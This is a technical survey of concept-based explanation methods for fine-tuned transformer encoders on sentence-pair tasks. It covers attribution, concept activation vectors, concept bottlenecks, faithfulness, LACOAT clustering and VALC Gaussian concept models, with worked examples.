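# Concept-based explanations of predictions by fine-tuned transformer language models

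## Sentence-pair models and what a concept explanation claims

A transformer language model is a neural network that turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and then revises those vectors layer by layer to take account of the surrounding words. Developers usually train the network on a large body of plain text, then fine-tune it by training it a little further on labelled examples of one task. The resulting model outputs a label or a score without an explanation. Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for finding the reasons for that output in the vectors. In this literature, a concept is a group of vectors, a distribution over them or a direction among them that a person can name, such as government, farming or negation. An explanation of a prediction lists a few concepts with a number for how much each one contributed.

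Researchers developed many of the main methods between 2022 and 2024 and tested them on encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, transformers that represent a whole text at once instead of continuing it word by word. Most published measurements come from tasks with a single input text, such as sorting news articles or rating film reviews. There is far less evidence for sentence-pair tasks, in which the output depends on the relation between two input sentences, and some findings from single-text tasks do not hold for them.

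### Five tasks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of nine English tasks built from existing datasets. Five of the tasks cover the main kinds of judgement about two sentences, and *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, prints a real example of each.

MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, contains pairs of sentences from online news, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. In one pair, the first sentence quotes Donald Rumsfeld: "We acted because we saw the existing evidence in a new light". The second reports the same remark in the third person, and the label is "equivalent". QQP does the same for questions from the website Quora. One pair, labelled as not duplicates, has a question about which attributes made a person desirable in ancient Rome and another about how a beginner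 gets into an IT company.

RTE and MNLI test entailment, which means that the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of the other. In one RTE pair, the first sentence is about a census in which some 3,000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians. The second sentence, "Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants," does not follow from the first, even though every word in it has a match there. MNLI adds a third label for contradiction. In one example, a speaker from Saint Louis recalls the Cardinals as mostly a losing team, and the hypothesis is that they have always won.

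In STS-B, the model predicts a number for how similar two sentences are. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) defines the scale as 0 to 5, though the GLUE paper gives it as 1 to 5. A 5 means complete equivalence, a 3 means rough equivalence with some important information different or missing, a 1 means only a shared topic, and a 0 means no similarity. For example, the pair "Representatives for Puretunes could not immediately be reached for comment Wednesday" and "Puretunes representatives could not be located Thursday to comment on the suit" is labelled 3.25. The label is a fraction because it averages several people's scores.

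Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, reported the following training sizes, and these test results for the smaller of their two models, BERT-base.

| Task | Output | Training pairs | BERT-base on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | paraphrase or not | 3,500 | F1 88.9 |
| QQP | duplicate or not | 363,000 | F1 71.2 |
| RTE | entailed or not | 2,500 | accuracy 66.4% |
| MNLI | entailment, contradiction or neutral | 392,000 | accuracy 84.6% |
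| STS-B | score from 0 to 5 | 5,700 | rank correlation 85.8 |

F1 combines the share of actual positives that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. On RTE, where the two classes are about equal in size, this model gets a third of the answers wrong, while random guessing would get half wrong. An accurate explanation of such a model will sometimes have to show that a prediction was made for bad reasons. The datasets have stayed in use longer than the models of 2018. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses MRPC, MNLI and RTE as test tasks.

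### One pair through BERT

BERT takes the Puretunes pair as a single sequence: a special token [CLS], the first sentence, a separator [SEP], the second sentence and another [SEP]. The tokenizer splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, so a rare name may become several pieces. For each piece, the model adds three learned vectors, one for the piece itself, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. In BERT-base, each vector has 768 numbers.

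Twelve layers then revise the vectors. In each layer of BERT-base, twelve attention heads each compute a set of attention weights for every position. These weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the head mixes in information from all positions in those proportions. Any word can attend to any word in either sentence, as *Explicit Pairwise Word Interaction Modeling Improves Pretrained Transformers* (2019) stresses. Older systems commonly encoded each sentence alone and then compared them, whereas BERT does both at once. The vector that a layer assigns to a word in its context is called a contextual embedding. The embedding of "located" in the second sentence can therefore carry information about "reached" in the first, and a concept found in the words of one sentence may partly describe the other.

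After the last layer, BERT passes only the embedding of the first token, the [CLS] vector, to the prediction head. The head multiplies this vector by a small matrix of weights and converts the results into probabilities. For MRPC, which has two labels, the matrix has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million in the rest of the model. For STS-B, the head has one output, the score. Changing the final-layer embedding of "located" without changing the [CLS] vector would therefore not change the prediction. Word embeddings from earlier layers do feed into the [CLS] vector, but those from the last layer do not, so a method that describes concepts in last-layer word embeddings describes something that does not affect the prediction.

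Fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, not just those in the new head. Devlin and colleagues ran three passes over each GLUE training set, and anyone could replicate all of their results in about an hour on one of Google's TPU machines. In pre-training, the [CLS] vector was used to predict whether one passage really followed another, and Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning.

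In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. They trained small classifiers on the frozen embeddings to recover linguistic properties such as part of speech or which words refer to the same thing. After fine-tuning on MNLI, these classifiers lost between 0.2 and 2.2 points of F1 across eight properties, compared with 6 to 24 points for classifiers that used word vectors without context. They also measured how similar the embeddings of 5,000 tokens were to one another in each model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. For MNLI, the differences arose mainly in the top layers. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirmed the pattern and found that even the higher layers kept a correlation above 0.5 with their original state.

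A fine-tuned model still holds most of the grammatical and semantic information it acquired in pre-training, whether or not its predictions use it. Merchant and colleagues make this point about syntax, since earlier error analyses had shown fine-tuned models relying on cues such as word overlap. This is a persistent problem for concept explanations, because a concept can be clearly present in the embeddings without affecting the prediction.

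### Why scores for words fell short

The older way to explain a prediction is attribution, which gives each input word a score for its effect. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions around one input and uses the simple model's weights as scores. SHAP divides the credit among the words using Shapley values, which come from game theory. Some researchers use the attention weights from [CLS] to each word as importance scores. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), LIME's scores need not add up to the model's output, and LIME can assign a non-zero score to a word that is absent. The time needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of words, and researchers have not agreed on what it means to remove a word from a sentence.

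Another complaint is that attributions score words, and the same word can have different senses. The T5 paper includes two sentences from a dataset about word senses, "It was the deliberation of his act that was insulting" and "The deliberations of the jury". The word means intent in the first and discussion in the second, but an attribution of 0.4 to "deliberation" looks the same in both. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models* with the word "soft". Its embedding differs from one document to the next, so the model represents a distinction that can't be seen from the word alone. Concept methods start from the embeddings and can keep the senses apart. LACOAT does this by clustering words in context, and VALC, Wang and colleagues' own method, does it by fitting probability distributions.

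A word score does not show which sense of the word the model used. Readers can supply the right sense from the sentence, but if the model has confused two meanings, the score will not reveal it. Averaging scores over a dataset makes this worse because it combines all senses of a word. With sentence pairs, high scores on "reached" and "located" also do not establish that the model matched one with the other, and it is far from obvious that concepts do any better on this point. Wang and colleagues present concepts as a complement to word scores, which seems a suitably modest claim.

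### The parts of a concept explanation

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives a notation that fits most of the methods. It writes the model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the input, h produces an embedding and g turns that embedding into a prediction. *ConSim* cuts the model just before its last layer, so in DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, h(x) is the [CLS] vector and g is little more than the prediction head. Cutting at an earlier layer would put more of the model's computation in g.

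The choice of where to cut the model matters a good deal for sentence pairs. If the cut is at the [CLS] vector, h does all the comparison of the two sentences. Even an explanation that accounts for g perfectly then shows only which properties of the finished comparison led to "paraphrase", not how the model compared the sentences.

Given the cut, Poché and colleagues divide a concept explanation into three components.

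- The concept space is the set of concepts together with a rule t that maps an embedding to concept strengths, one number per concept. Many methods also have an approximate inverse t⁻¹ that rebuilds an embedding from the strengths, so that one can check whether g(t⁻¹(t(h(x)))) still gives the model's answer.
- Concept importance is a number for how much each concept contributed to a prediction. A concept can be strong in an embedding and have no importance, if g gives it no weight.
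- Interpretation attaches something readable to each concept, for example the words that activate it most or a short label from a person or a language model.

Suppose the Puretunes pair has a high value along one direction in the concept space, moving along that direction raises the similarity score, and an annotator has labelled the direction "unavailable for comment". Someone who explains the score with this concept claims that the direction captures something in the embedding, that it raised the score, and that the label fits. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The label is the part most people will remember, but it is the least connected to the computation, since the model would output the same score if the annotator had written "press relations".

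A post hoc method explains a trained model without retraining it, while a built-in method makes the concepts part of the architecture, so that the prediction has to pass through them. In either case, people can define the concepts in advance by collecting labelled examples, or an algorithm can discover concepts in the embeddings, to be named later. Poché and colleagues note that labelled concept datasets are hard to build and introduce human bias. Discovery doesn't need these datasets, but it may produce concepts that nobody can name. Most work on fine-tuned encoders is post hoc and relies on discovery, although the two earlier approaches it grew out of used human-defined concepts and dealt with images.

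### Two ancestors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017, usually cited as 2018, the year of conference publication). The user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images. Some experiments used only 30 images of a concept. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the examples. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v, which for this example is the rate at which the "zebra" score rises as the activation moves towards "striped". The concept's overall score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Since even a random set of images yields a vector,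 Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. The method does not require retraining the model, and it explains predictions for a whole class, whereas a map of important pixels explains a single picture. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes attacks that manipulate such explanations.

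The networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) first predict a list of human-specified concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions alone, so a user can correct a concept and see how the answer changes. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and arthritis severity as a numerical target, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On 200 bird species they did slightly worse, misclassifying 19.9% of birds against 17.5%. Koh and colleagues also found that linear classifiers recovered the concepts much less accurately from the ordinary networks, so a post hoc method may look for a concept that the model never learned. Later papers criticized bottleneck models too. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful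 in the input. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the leakage of unintended information through the bottleneck, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) disputes that the bottleneck exists. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reviews variants in which a language model proposes the concepts, and also warns that predicted concepts can contain unintended information about the answer.

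### Faithfulness and plausibility

Leakage is one form of a more general problem. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the standard vocabulary for it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process for a prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Either can occur without the other. For example, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce a justification for each prediction. These justifications tend to be convincing, but nothing ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, especially when a decision has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be persuasive whether or not the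 prediction was correct.

Concept explanations are especially prone to this confusion because they are valued for being readable. Suppose a model labels two news sentences as paraphrases, and the explanation is that both contain words from a "politics" concept, as in the MRPC example that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate VALC. The explanation sounds reasonable, even though a shared topic scores only 1 out of 5 on the similarity scale that Cer and colleagues use, and many pairs of sentences about politics are not paraphrases. Even a careful reading of the explanation cannot show whether the topic contributed to the prediction or is merely something the two sentences have in common.

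Determining whether an explanation is faithful requires an experiment on the model, such as concept ablation, which removes a concept from an internal vector to see whether the prediction changes. No experiment observes the reasoning process directly, so each one is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the results of these proxies can vary with the task and the model.

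## Concepts as clusters of words in context

The simplest way to extract concepts from a model is to collect the embeddings of many words in context and group those that lie close together. Each group is a candidate concept, which a person can try to name by reading its words and the sentences they came from. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to BERT before fine-tuning. Other researchers have since applied it to fine-tuned models, and LACOAT uses it to explain single predictions.

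### Building the clusters

The first step is to run a body of text through the model and store the embedding of each word at one layer. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the word's embedding is the average of the pieces' embeddings. Agglomerative clustering then starts with each embedding in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until a chosen number, K, remain.

Ward's criterion determines which two to merge. It selects the pair whose merger adds least to the total within-cluster variance, meaning the sum of squared Euclidean distances from each embedding to the mean of its cluster. For clusters A and B with means m_A and m_B, a merger adds

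|A| · |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of embeddings in them. Merging two single embeddings at a squared distance of 10 adds 5. Merging two clusters of 100 whose means are equally far apart adds 500, so large groups stay separate unless they are very close.

Researchers choose the number of clusters, K, by judgement. Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000 for about 210,000 words of news text, because smaller values gave many clusters of over 1,000 words and larger values gave many with fewer than five different words. Two standard automatic methods for choosing K gave unreliable results. Later work on fine-tuned models mostly uses 400 to 600 clusters.

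Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's last layer and found 243 (87%) meaningful. The standard was generous because any linguistic relation counted, including a shared suffix or a position at the start of a sentence. Some distinctions between clusters were fine. For example, two neighbouring clusters contained decimal numbers, but one had percentages and the other sums of money. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper" and "maid" with "mothers" and "aunt", although the sentences did not give the person's sex.

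The method requires the distance between every pair of embeddings, which limits how much text it can handle, so researchers first remove some word occurrences. LACOAT drops words that occur fewer than five times and keeps at most 20 randomly chosen occurrences of each remaining word, on the assumption that no word has more than 20 distinct uses. A word that occurs 5,000 times therefore has no more weight than one that occurs 20 times. LACOAT keeps every [CLS] vector.

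### What fine-tuning does to the clusters

In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared clusters before and after fine-tuning, layer by layer. They used BERT, the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, and ALBERT (a smaller model whose layers share the same weights). The tasks were sentiment (SST-2), hate speech detection and MNLI. For each task, they ran the training text through the original and fine-tuned models, made 600 clusters per layer, and counted two clusters as matching if they shared at least 95% of their words.

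After fine-tuning on sentiment, the lower layers kept many of their old clusters, but the overlap shrank in higher layers and disappeared near the top. Even in BERT's embedding layer, below its twelve transformer layers, only about half of the clusters had a match. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers had any overlap. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to the shared weights, which give ALBERT less capacity to preserve what it learned before fine-tuning.

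After fine-tuning, the upper layers contained clusters tied to the labels. A cluster counted as positive if at least 95% of its words came from sentences labelled positive. The original models had no such clusters in any layer. The models fine-tuned on sentiment had them in their final layers, and ALBERT had them from layer 3 onwards. Clusters that matched a part of speech, such as past-tense verbs, fell to under 5% of the clusters in BERT's final layers. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging instead, about 84% of the clusters in the final layers matched a tag, compared with at most 23% before.

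This is compatible with the finding by Merchant and colleagues that fine-tuned models retain most of their grammatical information, because the two methods detect different things. A trained classifier can recover part of speech from a few directions in the embedding, even if embeddings differ only slightly along those directions. Clustering by squared distance detects only the largest differences, which concern sentiment after the model is fine-tuned on sentiment. A property missing from the clusters may therefore still be present in the embeddings, and the model may still use it.

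The hate speech models also developed label clusters, but the models for MNLI, the only sentence-pair task in the study, did not. Durrani and colleagues suggest that single words indicate the label in the first two tasks, whereas entailment depends on how the premise relates to the hypothesis. They also suspect that MNLI relies on phrases, which their word clusters cannot represent.

In a further test, adding words from the label clusters to the front of sentences with the opposite prediction flipped BERT's sentiment prediction in 41% to 45% of cases. For ALBERT on hate speech, words from toxic clusters flipped up to 91.5% of non-toxic predictions to toxic, while words from non-toxic clusters never flipped a toxic prediction. The models clearly respond to single words, but the experiment changes the input and not the cluster, so it doesn't establish that the models use the grouping.

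### From clusters to an explanation

A list of clusters describes a model in general, so explaining one prediction also requires finding which clusters were involved. *NxPlain*, a web tool by Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2023), does this by running an attribution method on the sentence and displaying the clusters that contain the highest-scoring words. In one sentiment example, the most influential word was "captures", and its cluster consisted of positive verbs.

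In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into LACOAT (latent concept attribution). They added a classifier that places new words in existing clusters and a language model that describes the result, and they tested each step separately. They used BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned on part-of-speech tagging, film review sentiment, toxicity and MNLI.

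LACOAT clusters the training set as described above, with K set to 400 for sentiment and MNLI and 600 for the other two tasks. No one knows the correct clusters, so Yu and colleagues counted how many had a dominant label, meaning one shared by over 90% of the members. In BERT's last layer, 87% of clusters had a dominant label for part of speech, 78% for sentiment and 0% for MNLI. Some of the mixed clusters still made sense, such as one that combined countries with their adjectives ("Sweden", "Swedish").

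For sentiment, it is debatable whether a higher figure is better. RoBERTa reached 95%, but a cluster whose words come almost entirely from negative reviews mostly repeats the prediction. Such a cluster explains something only if its words have more in common than the label.

**Selecting words.** LACOAT selects the important words with integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. A gradient is the rate at which the model's output F changes when one number in its input changes. The gradient at the actual input can mislead. Once a model is nearly certain of its answer, the output hardly moves any more, so even the word that made it certain may have a gradient close to zero. Integrated gradients start from an uninformative baseline x′ and average the gradient along the straight line from there to the input x:

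IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For example, let F(x) = x², with an input of 3 and a baseline of 0. As x goes from 0 to 3, the gradient rises from 0 to 6 and averages 3, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals F(3) − F(0). However many variables F has, their scores add up to the difference between its output at the input and its output at the baseline.

LACOAT uses a vector of zeros as the baseline and approximates the integral with 500 steps. It then takes words in descending order of score until their scores add up to at least half of the total. If the top three words have 35%, 20% and 15% of the total, it passes only the first two to the next step. The calculation works at any layer, where F is the part of the model above that layer.

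In the last layer, only the [CLS] vector affects the prediction, so it gets the whole score. Yu and colleagues consider this layer the most informative, but for sentiment its explanation is a cluster of [CLS] vectors, which they present as five random training reviews from that cluster. This explanation contains no words from the input, so explanations in words have to come from lower layers, where the clusters fit the task less well. In one example from RoBERTa, a word with negative sentiment was grouped at layer 0 with comparatives and superlatives of both positive and negative sentiment, and at layer 6 with negative adjectives and adverbs.

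To test the selection, Yu and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring embedding lay in a cluster dominated by the predicted label. In BERT's last layer, it did so 94% of the time for parts of speech and over 99% for sentiment. The high sentiment figure is unsurprising, because the head has to separate positive from negative using that same [CLS] vector. At layer 9, the figure is only 32%, because few clusters there have a dominant label.

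**Assigning clusters.** Agglomerative clustering groups only the embeddings it was given, so a word in a new sentence has no cluster yet. LACOAT assigns one with logistic regression, a linear classifier that computes a score for each of the K clusters from the embedding and picks the highest. Its training data are the clustered embeddings, with their cluster numbers as labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on 90% of them and tested it on the rest. These are the results for BERT on sentiment:

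| Layer | Correct cluster ranked first | In the top two | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 92.7% | 97.8% |
| 12 | 68.2% | 83.2% | 94.2% |

At layer 0, an embedding depends on little more than the word and its position, so the occurrences of one word lie together and are easy to assign to the right cluster. In higher layers, context moves them apart and the space becomes crowded. Yu and colleagues cite earlier findings that embeddings in upper layers are anisotropic, which means that they point in similar directions. Neighbouring clusters then lie so close that a small difference puts an embedding on the wrong side of a boundary. If this causes the errors, the right cluster should usually rank just below the one chosen, and the top-five column supports this.

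Fine-tuning probably contributes as well. BERT's last layer has 230 clusters dominated by negative reviews, and sentiment training doesn't require the model to separate them. Part-of-speech tagging requires finer distinctions, and its last-layer figures are better, at 84% for the first choice and 99% for the top five.

LACOAT shows users only the first choice, which in the last layer is wrong for nearly one embedding in three. These errors may do little harm if the neighbouring cluster would lead to the same description, but the accuracy figures don't show whether it would. The figures may also overstate accuracy on new text, because the test embeddings were included in the clustering.

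Finally, LACOAT describes the cluster by asking ChatGPT what the input sentence and the cluster's contents have in common. The prompt leaves out the predicted label because, when Yu and colleagues included it, ChatGPT linked the sentence and the cluster to that label whether or not it was correct.

This is the weakest step, as annotators judged ChatGPT's description accurate in only 22 of 50 cases. In one of the inaccurate cases, the model had incorrectly tagged the adjective "deputy". The word's cluster mixed nouns and adjectives, which hinted at the mistake, but ChatGPT described all the words as nouns. In such cases the raw list of words is a better explanation than the summary.

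Subtracting the selected cluster's mean from the [CLS] vector changed up to 46% of RoBERTa's predictions, which is some evidence that the clusters matter to the prediction. The accuracy of the steps does not measure this.

### Cost and small datasets

Clustering takes the most computing resources, but it happens only once per dataset. The number of pairwise distances grows with the square of the number of embeddings, so twice as many words need four times the memory. Dalvi and colleagues estimated about 400 GB for 200,000 embeddings. Explaining a new sentence takes much less computing. It requires roughly 500 passes through the model for the integrated gradients, and about 300,000 multiplications per selected word to choose among 400 clusters.

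The training set can also be too small. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, Yu and colleagues got sparse clusters that did not form clear concepts. The RTE and MRPC training sets are larger than that, but not much larger, and the smallest training sets in the LACOAT experiments had 9,000 examples. Anyone who applies the method to these two tasks should check the clusters by hand first.

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) tried two algorithms that need less computation than agglomerative clustering in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*. K-means starts with K centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps. The Leaders algorithm makes one pass through the data to merge embeddings that are very close, then applies agglomerative clustering to the merged points. They tested each algorithm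 by counting how many of its clusters in a BERT tagger matched a single part of speech for at least 95% of their words.

| Algorithm | Embeddings | Clusters that match a tag | Memory | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 421 GB | 14.2 hours |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 14 GB | 9.0 hours |

K-means did better even on the same 245,000 embeddings, with 60.2%. These results give no evidence that its assumption of roughly spherical clusters does much harm, although Yu and colleagues object that it may miss groups with irregular shapes. The larger capacity of K-means also allows clusters with phrases of two to five words, which Durrani and colleagues had missed in their MNLI analysis.

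Hawasly and colleagues also found that filtering out words by frequency can lose concepts. When they removed words that occurred fewer than five or more than 1,000 times, the share of part-of-speech tags with at least one matching cluster fell from 56% to 29% in a middle layer of Llama 2, a model that generates text. LACOAT's cap of 20 occurrences is a different filter, but it also discards data to save memory and may lose concepts in the same way.

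### Successors in 2025 and 2026

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied the LACOAT method to models of program code, using K-means with 350 clusters. Their results support the earlier finding that fine-tuning reshapes the last layer to suit the task. Before fine-tuning, CodeBERT scored 0.72 out of 1 for agreement with syntactic categories. The score rose to 0.87 after fine-tuning to label syntax and fell to 0.49 after fine-tuning to recognize programming languages.

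Two other methods replace clustering with a codebook, a list of a few hundred vectors that a small network learns while the language model stays fixed. The network maps each embedding to an entry and reconstructs the model's activations from these entries. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains the codebook to predict a higher layer from a lower one, such as layer 12 of BERT from layer 8. The resulting concepts separate uses of a word by their role in the task. For example, "entertainment" mapped to different entries in a negative and a positive film review.

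Garg and colleagues also showed 14 annotators word clouds for 19 film reviews and asked them to guess the model's prediction from the cloud alone. The annotators were right 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with LACOAT-style clusters, barely better than the 50% expected by chance with two possible answers. The sample is small, but 54% is a poor result for a method whose main appeal is that people can read its output.

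*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), co-written by LACOAT's first author, also learns a codebook, for a single layer, and compares it with LACOAT and K-means. With 500,000 embeddings, the codebook took about 9 minutes and 2.5 GB of memory, and K-means took 7 minutes and 17.5 GB. LACOAT needed three and a half hours for 100,000 embeddings and failed beyond 200,000.

They also removed each method's concept from the vector behind the prediction and measured how far the model's confidence changed. For RoBERTa, the three methods' results were within 0.02 of one another on all three datasets, and the codebook had a clearer advantage only on the generative models Llama 2 and Qwen. The choice of grouping algorithm therefore seems to matter little for faithfulness in a fine-tuned encoder, and K-means is the easiest to run. Both codebook papers used film reviews, news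 articles and toxic comments, so neither provides evidence on sentence pairs.

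## Concepts as probability distributions over embeddings

A cluster only lists the words that belong to it. A probability distribution also describes how widely those words spread, and it allows a word to belong partly to several concepts. In a one-dimensional example, one concept is centred on 0 with a variance of 0.25 and another is centred on 4 with a variance of 4. A word at 1.5 is nearer to the first centre, so K-means would assign it to the first concept. But its probability density is about ten times as high under the second concept, because that concept is wider.

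VALC (variational language concepts; Wang et al., 2024) represents each concept as a Gaussian distribution over contextual embeddings. It adapts the topic model, which treats a document as a mix of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. VALC uses concepts as the topics and embeddings in place of words. The method is post hoc. For sentence-pair tasks, it treats both sentences as one document.

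### Four required properties

Wang and colleagues first define what a conceptual interpretation must provide:

- Multi-level structure. The dataset has K concepts, each with a mean μₖ and a covariance Σₖ. Each document has a vector θ with its share of every concept, and each word j has a vector φⱼ with the word's share of every concept.
- Normalization. The shares in θ sum to one, and so do the shares in each φⱼ.
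- Additivity. A user can add a concept to an embedding or subtract it, which changes e to e ± xₖμₖ, where xₖ is an editing weight.
- Mutual information maximization. The concept shares of the document and its words have the greatest possible mutual information with the embeddings. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

None of these properties concerns the model's prediction. Normalized shares also show only which centre is closest to a data point, not whether any centre is close, as *EM Algorithms for Weighted-Data Clustering with Application to Audio-Visual Scene Analysis* (Gebru, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, 2015) points out. A word that fits none of VALC's concepts still gets shares that sum to one.

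### The generative model

VALC assumes that the embeddings of a document arose in three steps:

1. Draw the document's mix θ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α. A Dirichlet distribution generates lists of K non-negative numbers that sum to one.
2. For each word j, draw a single concept zⱼ with the probabilities in θ.
3. Draw the word's embedding eⱼ from the Gaussian of that concept, with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ for k = zⱼ.

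This assumption makes it possible to infer which concepts would most probably have generated the observed embeddings, although the transformer does not actually produce embeddings this way.

Ordinary topic models count how often each word occurs. VALC replaces this count with an attention-based number wⱼ, which can be fractional. Let aⱼ be the last-layer attention weight from [CLS] to word j, averaged over the heads. Wang and colleagues tried three schemes for setting wⱼ. The first ignores attention and sets every count to 1. The second multiplies aⱼ by a fixed sequence length. The third divides aⱼ by the total attention on the document's words, excluding padding, and multiplies by the number of those words, so that the counts are proportional to attention and average 1.

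The likelihood of an embedding eⱼ under concept k is the Gaussian density N(eⱼ; μₖ, Σₖ) raised to the power wⱼ, the embedding's count. A count of 2 therefore has the same effect as observing the embedding twice.

The last layer's attention weights determine how much [CLS] takes from each word's vector in the layer below, but VALC's concepts describe the word embeddings that the model outputs. If these are last-layer embeddings, as the description suggests, the weights measure the relevance of different vectors from those the concepts describe.

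### The bound and the update rules

Calculating the exact probabilities of θ and the concepts zⱼ is infeasible, so VALC approximates them. It uses a Dirichlet distribution with parameters γ for θ and the probabilities φⱼ for zⱼ. Together these form an approximate distribution q. VALC chooses γ and φ to maximize the evidence lower bound, a quantity that in a standard model never exceeds the log probability of the data:

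L = E[log p(θ | α)] + ∑ⱼ E[log p(zⱼ | θ)] + ∑ⱼ E[log p(eⱼ | zⱼ)] − E[log q(θ)] − ∑ⱼ E[log q(zⱼ)]

Here E is an average over q, and ∑ is a sum, while Σₖ is a covariance. The third term equals ∑ⱼ ∑ₖ wⱼ φⱼₖ log N(eⱼ; μₖ, Σₖ) and rewards concepts that fit the embeddings. The first and fourth terms together penalize a document mix far from its prior, and the second and fifth penalize word shares that differ from the document mix.

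Wang and colleagues give four update rules:

φⱼₖ ∝ wⱼ |Σₖ|^(−1/2) exp[Ψ(γₖ) − Ψ(∑ᵢ γᵢ) − ½(eⱼ − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (eⱼ − μₖ)]

γₖ = αₖ + ∑ⱼ wⱼ φⱼₖ

μₖ = ∑ wⱼ φⱼₖ eⱼ / ∑ wⱼ φⱼₖ

Σₖ = ∑ wⱼ φⱼₖ (eⱼ − μₖ)(eⱼ − μₖ)ᵀ / ∑ wⱼ φⱼₖ

Ψ is the digamma function, and Ψ(γₖ) − Ψ(∑ᵢ γᵢ) is the average of log θₖ under the current Dirichlet distribution. A word is therefore assigned more strongly to a concept when the concept has a larger share of the document, and less strongly when the word is farther from the concept's centre, relative to the concept's spread. The algorithm alternates between updating φ and γ for each document, then updates μ and Σ with sums over all the words in the dataset. About three passes through the data are enough. To explain a new document, VALC keeps μ and Σ fixed and updates only φ and γ.

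The second rule also works for part of a document. Summing over the words in a phrase gives the strength of each concept in that phrase, and doing the same for each sentence in a pair could show the mix of concepts in each one.

### One pass by hand

Suppose embeddings have one dimension and there are two concepts, centred on 0 and 4, both with variance 1. A document has two words, with embeddings 1 and 3. The second word gets three times as much attention as the first, so the counts are 0.5 and 1.5. Let α = (1, 1) and start from γ = (2, 2).

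The two values of γ are equal, so the digamma terms cancel and only the distances matter. The word at 1 has squared distances of 1 and 9 from the two centres. Its shares are proportional to exp(−0.5) and exp(−4.5), a ratio of about 55 to 1, which gives φ₁ = (0.982, 0.018). By symmetry, φ₂ = (0.018, 0.982). Then

γ₁ = 1 + 0.5 × 0.982 + 1.5 × 0.018 = 1.518

γ₂ = 1 + 0.5 × 0.018 + 1.5 × 0.982 = 2.482

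Dividing by their sum, 4, gives a document mix of (0.38, 0.62). Repeating the two updates until they converge changes this only slightly, to (0.37, 0.63). With equal counts, the mix would be (0.5, 0.5), so the second concept's larger share comes entirely from attention.

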